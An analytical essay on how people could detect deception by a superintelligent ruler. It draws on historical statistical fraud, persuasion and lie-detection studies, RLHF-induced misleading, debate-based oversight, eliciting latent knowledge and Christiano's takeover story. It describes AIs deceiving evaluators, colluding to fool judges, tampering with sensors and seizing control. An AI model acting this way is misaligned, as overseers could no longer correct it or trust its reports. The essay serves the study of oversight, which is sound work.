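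In 1951, a former head of a regional statistical office who had reached the West and wrote as "P. Galin" explained that officials had inflated the total partly by using the control forms. Two years later another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied that falsifying a census was too complicated and risky even for the Soviet government. Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, notes that most specialists shared Marchenko's view until the archives opened in the late 1980s. They had rejected the correct explanation for more than thirty years, mainly because they thought the fraud would have been too difficult.

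The archives also revealed a fraud that nobody had suspected. Officials had removed the census forms of 759,550 prisoners from the northern and eastern regions that held the labour camps, and had added 758,743 forms to the populations of Ukraine and Kazakhstan, where the famine had killed many people. Tolts inferred that these were largely the same forms, partly because the totals nearly matched and the proportion of men was similar (92.3% of the added forms and 91.6% of all camp prisoners). The transfer hid both the camps and the famine, and it changed the apparent ethnic make-up of Kazakhstan. The official results showed more Russians than Kazakhs there, but Tolts estimates that there were more Kazakhs.

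Even with the archives open, researchers' estimates of the true population in 1939 range from 167.6 to 168.9 million, partly because poorly written instructions may have led census takers to count some people twice.

### Infant deaths in the 1970s

In 1967, Leonid Brezhnev boasted that Soviet life expectancy had reached 70, though it was already declining. Soviet statisticians normally calculated life expectancy over two years, but they then published a figure of 70 for a single year, from mid-1970 to mid-1971. Figures released in the late 1980s gave 69.3 for 1969–70 and 69.4 for 1970–71. The false figure was less than a year too high, and the main clue that it was false was the unusual one-year period.

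Infant mortality was harder to disguise. The official rate rose from 26.4 deaths per 1,000 births in 1973 to 31.4 in 1976, but the government stopped publishing it after 1975. For years afterwards, the statistical yearbook repeated that only 3.2% of newborns died before the age of five. This was barely possible by 1976, because if 31.4 in every 1,000 died in their first year, no more than 0.6 could have died in the next four.

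In 1980 two Western specialists, Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, published *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR*. The New York Review of Books stressed that they relied on information Soviet authorities had themselves released. National figures showed infant mortality rising by more than a third between 1970 and 1975. For later years, Feshbach had to use scattered local reports. He also allowed for the roughly 14% of infant deaths that the Soviet definition left out, and estimated that the rate could be as high as 40 per 1,000.

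The government resumed publication in October 1986. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) gives the new figures as 24.7 for 1970, 27.3 for 1980 and 26 for 1985. Correcting the 1980 figure for the missing 14% gives about 32, so Feshbach's upper estimate was probably too high if the government had not falsified the new figures. But he was right that the government had hidden a rise in the reported rate.

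It is less clear whether more babies were really dying. Officials in Central Asia had failed to register many infant deaths, so better registration would have raised the reported rate even if the true rate had not changed. Maksudov, a pseudonymous demographer, noticed that the implied rate in the Soviet Union's Asian regions fell by more than 20% in 1960, stayed flat for twelve years and then rose by 50% in four. Real death rates are unlikely to move this way. He recalculated the rates assuming that mortality in the Asian regions had followed the trend in Russia and Ukraine, which reduced the national rise in the 1970s to between 10% and 15%.

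The CIA's memo on his article, *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), rejects much of his explanation for Soviet mortality but agrees that the recent rise may be somewhat overstated. *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* calls the evidence for any real increase since 1971 weak. A later Soviet analysis, *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), reports that between 1972 and 1976 the rate rose by 55.5% in rural areas but by only 23.6% in towns. Better registration in the countryside could explain this difference, but so could worse rural medicine.

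People can also misjudge why a figure is missing. Western researchers noticed in the 1970s that many Soviet population statistics had disappeared. Tolts found that political censors had removed the figures on infant deaths, while the military had removed those on age and sex because they might reveal the country's strength. A steward might also withhold some figures, such as those on suicide if it feared imitation. People would learn more from missing figures if they knew which ones the ruler had stopped publishing just before the results would have embarrassed it.

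### China's famine and Argentina's prices

During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign to industrialise China that began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests while people starved. Refugees described the hunger, but outsiders couldn't tell how many had died. Demographers made their first well-founded estimates in the early 1980s, after China released results from its censuses of 1953, 1964 and 1982 and from a large survey that asked women about all the children they had given birth to.

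The method rests on a simple relation:

later population = earlier population + births − deaths + net migration

Suppose a country has 100 people at one census and 105 at the next, with 30 births in between and no migration. Then 25 people must have died, and a register that lists only 15 deaths has missed 10. Women who survive a famine can still report the children they bore before and during it, including those who died, so China's 1982 fertility survey let researchers estimate births without relying on the registers of the time. In 1984, Ansley Coale estimated about 27 million excess deaths from the Great Leap Forward famine, and Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated about 30 million. Outsiders took more than twenty years to discover the scale of the famine, and they needed later censuses that the government chose to conduct and publish.

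Economists detected Argentina's false inflation figures much faster. The country was a democracy, but in early 2007 its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and private economists soon doubted the results. From October 2007, the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. Over the next three and a half years, his index showed Argentine inflation of about 20% a year, compared with an official figure of about 8%. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his indexes roughly matched the official ones. Without that comparison, the Argentine government could have argued that online prices simply rise faster than other prices.

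Shoppers could also notice a discrepancy this large. Prices double in less than four years at 20% annual inflation and in nine years at 8%.

### Night lights as an independent measure

Online prices can check inflation only in countries with online shops, but satellites can check economic growth almost everywhere, because richer places tend to use more light at night. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martinez used satellite images of night lights to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. A government can alter its own GDP figures more easily than images from another country's satellite.

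The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It combines GDP data from the World Bank, average brightness from American military weather satellites, and an index of political freedom from the organisation Freedom House. The key quantity is the *elasticity* of GDP to light, which is roughly the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), sets out the main equation, which in simplified form is:

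ln(GDP) = a·ln(light) + b·autocracy + c·autocracy·ln(light) + country effect + year effect

The country effect allows for lasting differences, such as a country that has always been dimly lit for its income, and the year effect for changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite. The elasticity is a + c·autocracy, so c measures how much steeper the relation between light and reported GDP is in autocracies. If governments report honestly and light is equally informative everywhere, c should be zero.

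Martinez found that c is positive, so the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. As a hypothetical example, if a 10% rise in light went with reported growth of 3% in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies, the autocracies' figure would be 35% higher. This matches his estimate that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

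To correct a reported figure, we divide it by 1.35. A reported 5% becomes:

5% / 1.35 ≈ 3.7%

The difference accumulates. A government that reports 5% growth every year for twenty years is claiming that its economy has become 2.65 times as large, whereas 3.7% annual growth would have made it about 2.07 times as large.

This is an average, so it can't show that any particular government lied in any particular year. Economists still disagree about China, for example. Some studies find that it systematically exaggerated its growth, others find no manipulation, and some conclude that growth was higher than reported. The earlier version of Martinez's paper, which used fewer countries and a shorter period, estimated a smaller exaggeration, between 15% and 30% in the most autocratic countries.

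#### Which figures governments exaggerated

Outsiders can check some components of GDP more easily than others. In the earlier version, Martinez found the steeper slope only in investment and government spending, which depend heavily on information from the government. He did not find it in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which outsiders can partly check against household surveys.

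The slope was also steeper when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and the year before an election. Some poor countries had a reason not to exaggerate, because the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries offers grants and cheap loans only below a certain national income. Among countries that had once qualified, the steeper slope appeared only after they crossed that threshold. The steeper slope was also absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data. Honest differences between economies could explain these results only if they followed this pattern of incentives quite closely.

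#### Objections to using light

Light is an imperfect measure of income. A country can grow by expanding its banks without becoming much brighter, or become brighter because the government has connected poor villages to the grid. If autocracies grow in different ways from democracies, Martinez might be mistaking those differences for lies. He tested whether industry, urbanisation, access to electricity or the government's ability to collect statistics explained the steeper slope. None of them did, but some difference he didn't measure still could.

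The satellite data are imperfect too. The sensors can't register any increase in a city centre's brightness beyond their maximum. The data also contain random error, and *Noisy Night Lights Data* examines how this affects research on developing countries. Martinez found that his result held after he allowed for the brightness limit and for changes of satellite. Random error unrelated to the type of government would make one country's figure less reliable, but it wouldn't by itself make autocracies look dishonest.

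### Whether the same checks would work on a world ruler

All these discoveries depended on something the government couldn't control or had failed to control. A superintelligence that ruled the whole world would leave people fewer such openings.

Outsiders found these false statistics using sources the governments didn't control, such as supermarket websites in Argentina and American satellites in Martinez's study of autocracies. A world ruler could own every satellite and shop, and tampering with the sensors might be easier for it than lighting empty streets to fool them. With no other governments, there would be no trading partners to keep a second record of exports and imports. People might still have thermometers, scales and old telescopes, some of which could detect the heat and light from very large industry.

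The estimates for China worked because births, deaths and population have to add up, and human statisticians found it hard to falsify all of them consistently. A superintelligence could simulate a whole population, give every imaginary person a birth, a job and a death, and publish totals that matched. Checking one official series against another would then reveal nothing. But the figures would still have to agree with what people see. If the ruler hid a million deaths, it would have to explain to the families why their relatives were missing.

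Galin could describe the fraud because he had helped run a regional office and then reached a country where he could publish. If a superintelligence ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign country to flee to. It would also need no human statisticians, so there may be nobody with inside knowledge of its statistics. People who built or repaired its machines might know some of the facts, and a self-governing island could give them a place to speak. But others might not believe them. Specialists on the Soviet Union preferred Marchenko's account to Galin's, even though Galin was right.

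Officials made mistakes that a superintelligence could avoid. Stalin announced population figures before the census was taken, so an honest count was bound to contradict him. Later officials chose an odd period for life expectancy and reprinted the same sentence about infant deaths for years. A superintelligence could work out the consequences of a false figure before publishing it. It would also know that suddenly ending a series attracts attention, and could replace an embarrassing figure with a plausible one. Marchenko's argument that a fraud is too complicated to attempt was wrong about human officials, and would be much weaker if applied to a superintelligence.

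Archives provided proof about the 1937 and 1939 Soviet censuses only because the government became more open and then collapsed. A ruler that nobody can remove may never open its archives. It could also rewrite them, or keep no true figures in a form people could read. Even if the archives did open, it might be too late, since most of the adults in the 1937 census had died before anyone could publish its results.

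These differences affect how much finding no fraud should reassure people. Suppose, for illustration, that every keeper falsifies some important figure and no steward does. If investigators would catch 80% of keepers, finding no fraud has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.2, or 5, which raises the probability of a steward from 50% to 83%. If they would catch only 2%, the ratio is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, and the probability rises only to about 50.5%. Both ratios would be lower if some keepers had no bad news to hide and so falsified nothing.

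Even then, discovering a fraud would be strong evidence of a manipulative keeper, because a benevolent steward would seldom need to invent good news. But people would first have to rule out honest errors, as the dispute over infant registration shows.

### What one person could check

Some comparisons need neither a laboratory nor the ruler's cooperation. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd 2003) used child and adult heights, along with archival death records, to re-examine a period when both official and Western figures showed steady economic growth. Childhood illness and hunger can stunt growth, so height is a lasting record of early health that even a parent can measure with a tape.

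| Official claim | What one person could compare it with | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Few people die | Deaths among people she knows | Deaths in other places |
| Children are healthy | Local children's heights and old family records | Harm that doesn't slow growth |
| Prices are stable | Hours of work needed to buy the same basket of food | Shortages elsewhere |
| Past figures haven't changed | A yearbook printed before the handover | Figures that were false when printed |

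Martinez cites evidence that Argentine households interpreted possibly biased inflation figures in a sophisticated way instead of simply believing them.

How much one person could learn depends on the size of the lie. Suppose the official death rate for people like her acquaintances is 5 per 1,000 a year and the true rate is 10. If she keeps track of 150 people for ten years, replacing those who die, she should see about 7.5 deaths if the official rate is right and 15 if it isn't. Assuming the deaths are independent, seeing exactly 15 would be about 18 times as likely under the true rate as under the official one. If the true rate were 5.5, she would expect 8.25 deaths, which is too close to 7.5 for her to tell the two rates apart.

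A thousand people could detect the smaller lie by adding up their tallies if they knew different people and the ruler couldn't alter the results on the way. Meeting in person with paper lists of names would be safer than entering numbers into the ruler's computers. They should also roll dice to choose some places to visit shortly before they leave, so that the ruler has less time to prepare those places. Such visits could reveal a hungry province or an empty town that the census lists as full, but they couldn't check a place the ruler kept everyone from reaching.

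## Experiments on people judging minds that outperform them

Measurements and death records can show that a ruler's figures are false, but not what the ruler wants. People ruled by a superintelligence would probably also try to judge its aims by talking to it. Nobody can yet test how well that would work, but researchers have tested how well people judge liars, expert persuaders and AIs that know more than the people judging them.

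### Telling when a person is lying

People are bad at spotting even each other's lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

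A listener's belief is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true. If she believes 61% of truths and 53% of lies, her belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. Her belief would raise the chance that the statement is true from 50% to about 53.5%.

Asking many listeners whether someone is lying helps only if they make different mistakes, and they may not. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that these judgments depend more on the liar than on the judge. People believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not seem credible, so many listeners might all trust the same liar.

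A superintelligence would probably seem credible whether or not it was honest, because it would seem competent. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match).

### AI against expert persuaders

Current AIs persuade people better than human experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI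 moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

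The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to a debater's pace. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. Its checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limit. Across humans and AIs, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

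The participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So if a superintelligence mixed falsehoods into its explanations, people's sense of its honesty would be nearly useless as a check.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

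Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But each effect came from a single conversation, typically 10 to 14 minutes long, and a superintelligent ruler could talk to people every day.

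A benevolent steward would be as persuasive as a manipulative keeper, so people couldn't judge a ruler's aims by its persuasiveness alone. To tell the two apart, they would need to react differently to an AI that informed them than to one that misled them.

### The same AI for and against conspiracies

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false, so the AI that argued for a theory was nearly always misleading the participant.

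The first experiment used a version of the model GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Participants' average belief in the theory began at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The effects were similar in size, so arguing for the truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average. But large changes were more often towards the truth, with 16% of participants moving at least 40 points away from a theory and 7% moving that far towards one.

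Participants also rated the AI afterwards:

| Rating | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative manner (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Perceived bias (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale of 1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The misleading AI did better on every measure except bias, where the difference could easily be due to chance. It also increased participants' trust in AI slightly more. If people under a superintelligence reacted this way, their feeling that it was unbiased would be almost no evidence either way, and growing trust would be very slight evidence of a keeper.

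This doesn't show that people prefer dishonesty. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI agreed with their suspicions while the other AI challenged them, and users of deployed assistants also tend to reward agreement. The researchers had allowed both AIs to lie, and about 12% of the other AI's claims were clearly false, compared with 27% for the misleading one.

The later results on trust are less clear. An experiment with ordinary GPT-4o found a similar difference in trust, but it could have been due to chance. When Costello and colleagues combined all the conversations from the four experiments where the AI had followed its instructions, participants rated the AI somewhat higher when it argued against conspiracies. The evidence doesn't establish that people trust a misleading AI more, or that they reliably notice when an AI is misleading them.

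Telling the AI to use only accurate information helped. It then raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 4.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. Only 6% of its claims for conspiracies were clearly false, so much of the remaining effect probably came from a misleading selection of true facts. Results also varied by developer. Of four newer models told to promote conspiracies, three did so effectively. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14.0 points after people talked with it.

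Corrections worked too. In the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and another copy of it then refuted its false claims. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had been deceived and used an AI that would reveal the deception, and people under a manipulative keeper might have neither advantage.

### Training an AI on human approval

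An AI can also learn to mislead people without anyone telling it to. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the AI learns to produce answers that this model rates highly. The AI could get higher ratings by improving its answers or just by making them look better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged the work of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more often correct.

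The model's wrong answers were more convincing after the training. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65% of them, up from 41%. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, it wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use but failed harder ones. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

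This makes approval weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose evaluators accept 80% of correct answers both before and after the training. They would then be about twice as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before the training (0.80 / 0.41), but only about 1.2 times as likely after it (0.80 / 0.65). If developers trained a future ruler on human approval, it might have learned to look like a steward before anyone gave it power, even if nobody intended this.

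The evaluators had little time and the models were weak by today's standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Researchers have since tried replacing simple approval with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that training with debate makes AIs less likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored. It also describes a study by Wells and colleagues in which such training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

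### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the opposing AI points it out.

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment with 507 people and the model Claude Opus 4.5. The questions came from little-known areas of science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of the model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI, which argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

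People living under one superintelligence would be more like the second group, because they would have only the ruler's account of itself. Still, debate helped modestly. Those who read debates began below the 50% expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve, and afterward they still chose wrongly about four times in ten. Combining several people's votes and giving confident voters more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having them discuss the question after the debate did not help.

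AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that might be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why results vary. In its experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, could agree or object, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models.

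In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge treated its objection as evidence in itself and checked much less after hearing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a second opinion could make people less careful. That would be dangerous if the second opinion also came from the ruler.

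### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability between it and the AI it oversees. They had AIs play four games, in which the overseer had to judge a debate, find a secret enemy among the players, spot a hidden fault in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

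They gave each AI an *Elo rating* in each role, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If the opponent's rating in the game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, 10^(400/400) is 10, so it wins with probability 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, its chance is 1/101, or about 1%. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens near zero.

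A more intelligent AI isn't always better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues model skill in a game as rising with general ability only between two limits. An AI below the lower limit can't play properly, and one above the upper limit gains nothing from more intelligence. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. People would therefore do best to test a superintelligence on questions where its extra intelligence doesn't help it, such as whether the number of graves matches the number of deaths it reported.

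They also considered a chain in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each have a 90% chance would succeed only 73% of the time. For a final AI 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in the secret-enemy game and about 10% in the other two. The debate figure is not very encouraging, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time.

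These are extrapolations, since the strongest AI in the study was only 274 points above the weakest in general ability, and a superintelligence might be further above people than any gap in the researchers' data. A more hopeful result was that on most sets of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Nobody knows whether this would hold for debaters far more capable than the judge.

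### From the laboratory to a ruler

A superintelligence could be much further ahead of the people judging it than the AI was in any of these experiments. Today's persuasive AIs get their advantage mainly by supplying facts faster than humans can. A superintelligence might also know which fact would convince a particular person, so limiting it to short, slow messages might not remove its advantage.

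The researchers could score the judges because they knew the right answers, or at least had a reliable way to check them. People ruled by a superintelligence would have no such way to check their judgments of its aims, so they couldn't learn by guessing, seeing the right answer and adjusting. A judge who learned to recognise errors in programs might be no better at recognising a bad motive.

The short sessions could understate or overstate how well people would judge a superintelligent ruler. Someone with three minutes might accept an answer that she would reject after a week in a library. But a superintelligence would have years to influence what she read there, and it could persuade her again whenever she began to return to her old opinion.

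People also knew they were in a study, even when they didn't know what the researchers were testing. This might have made them more suspicious, since psychologists sometimes deceive participants. It might also have made them careless, because a mistake had little effect on them. People ruled by a superintelligence would have much more reason to be right, but they could also be afraid of what they would find.

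### Easy checks and rival AIs

Optimists can reply that people don't need to match an AI to check it. If a superintelligence invents a medicine, doctors can give it to a random half of their patients and count how many recover in each half, without understanding the chemistry.

Rival AIs could make much harder questions easy to check. Suppose two AIs disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

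According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge with limited time answer questions in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that each wants to win. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which weak AIs could judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

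If one ruler controls every AI, the debaters may not compete. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might collude to deceive the judge. In the example of the million numbers, both AIs could give the same false total, leaving the judge no disagreement to follow. Or they could stage a debate in which one argues badly on purpose, leading people to trust the wrong side.

Similar AIs may be poor checks on each other even if none of them plans to deceive anyone. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss their answers after a debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models. In panels of copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop might be due to chance.

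Silence from other AIs would also be weaker evidence that the ruler was telling the truth if the ruler controlled them. Suppose ten independent AIs each have a 30% chance of exposing a lie by the ruler, and none of them objects to true statements. If the ruler lied, all ten would stay silent with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so their silence would be about 35 times as likely if the statement were true. If the ruler controlled all ten, they would stay silent either way, so their silence would provide no evidence about whether the statement was true.

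People might keep a genuine rival to the ruler by storing an AI before the handover and running it on computers the ruler couldn't reach. The stored AI would be far weaker, but it might still notice errors that people missed and point to something they could check themselves. Elasky and colleagues tested only critics as strong as the AI they criticised, so their results don't show how well a much weaker critic would do.

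## Asking the ruler what it knows and inspecting how it works

A ruler that hid a famine would still need the true figures to plan the next year's food supply, so people might learn more by getting those figures from the ruler than by counting everything themselves. They could question it in a way that made honest answers likely, or examine how it reasons, either in the notes it writes for itself or in the computations behind them. Researchers are trying both approaches on current AI models.

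### The vault and the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and machines for its owner to operate, so an AI runs them while the owner watches through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, works out what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video the owner would like best.

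Some of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos would look the same, so the owner would like them equally.

But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must take the picture into account. *Latent knowledge* is information like this, which an AI uses but doesn't show in its output. The owner could install more cameras and point them at each other, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on outwitting the machine that guards the diamond. They would rather train the AI to report what it knows.

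"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" covers only questions about plain facts, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, and leaves aside what the AI is trying to do. A solution would not directly reveal a ruler's aims. But if people could get a true answer to "Did you alter the death records?", they could check every instrument the ruler controlled.

### Two reporters that training can't tell apart

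The obvious method is to give the AI a second output, a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. People would train it on easy cases, where any tampering is clumsy and they are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

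| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe (in training) | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Clumsy theft (in training) | Empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Theft with skilful tampering (not in training) | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score. But if people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes.

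Suppose people ask their ruler whether a distant province has enough food. A human simulator would tell them whatever they would conclude from the ruler's published reports. Its answer could be false even if nobody designed the ruler to deceive and it had no wish to.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000, and gives counterexamples to the main types. One type would reward a reporter whose answers change when the real situation changes, even if the video stays the same. But a human simulator could pass by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video.

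Another proposal starts with a hypothetical thief who repeatedly steals a diamond and hides the theft by putting up a screen with a false picture on it. The thief is faster at each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would report every theft, but a human simulator would suddenly switch to saying that the diamond was safe once the video no longer showed the screen going up. Training could therefore penalise sudden changes of answer when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. Even a direct translator would then change its answers suddenly.

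These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case, but a method that doesn't meet that standard might still work on most real AIs. People ruled by a superintelligence would have a particular reason to want the standard met, because a failure would look to them like an honest answer.

### Sensors that nobody installed

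Some researchers have proposed asking the AI about sensors that don't exist. People would put cameras, microphones and scales in random places and train the AI to predict each sensor's reading from a description of its type and position. They could then ask it to predict the reading of a sensor they had never installed. If the camera showed a diamond, but the AI predicted that a scale would show a thief leaving heavier by exactly the diamond's weight, they would know something was wrong.

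This method may fail because every description in the training data matched a real sensor, so a capable AI may be able to tell that a newly described sensor doesn't exist. It may then predict what the records would contain if someone had typed in a false description, which reveals nothing about the vault.

Even if the AI interprets a question as people intended, a correct answer can mislead them. People might ask what an extra sensor would have shown if they had installed one. An AI that finds and tampers with every sensor would have tampered with that one too, so the correct answer would be a false reading. Similarly, people might ask their ruler what a visitor to a closed province would see. If the ruler would have prepared the province for any visitor, a truthful answer would describe the province as prepared, not as it is now.

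People could instead ask the AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering. But the AI might design one that produced alarming results whether or not anything was wrong. To prevent this, people could trust only short experiments, assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging a false alarm. If the tampering was very thorough, though, exposing it might take more steps, and the short experiments would then miss the most serious tampering.

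### A society in which every indicator looks good

In 2021 Christiano also wrote a story in which this failure affects a whole society. AIs run factories, investments and armies in ways that people can't follow, so people judge them by results. At first people catch some frauds. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages that would have revealed the loss.

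People fix each problem by adding checks. They audit the auditors, install more cameras and penalise any AI whose good results later turn out to be false. The checks work, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But AIs soon build and run the checks too, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI.

People correct every problem the indicators show until the machines eventually take over the sensors and replace the data with readings that always look good. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

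None of these AIs has to start with a secret plan. People trained them to prevent reports of trouble, and they can do that by controlling the reports. They resemble a distorting keeper, except that there are many of them. Christiano presents the story as a possible outcome that is worse than the one he expects.

The story also shows how warnings can lose their value. AIs trained to look for hidden dangers always find something frightening, and skeptical AI auditors always report a problem while other auditors never do. If each kind of auditor gives the same verdict whether or not there is a problem, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence either way.

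### Audits of models with planted secrets

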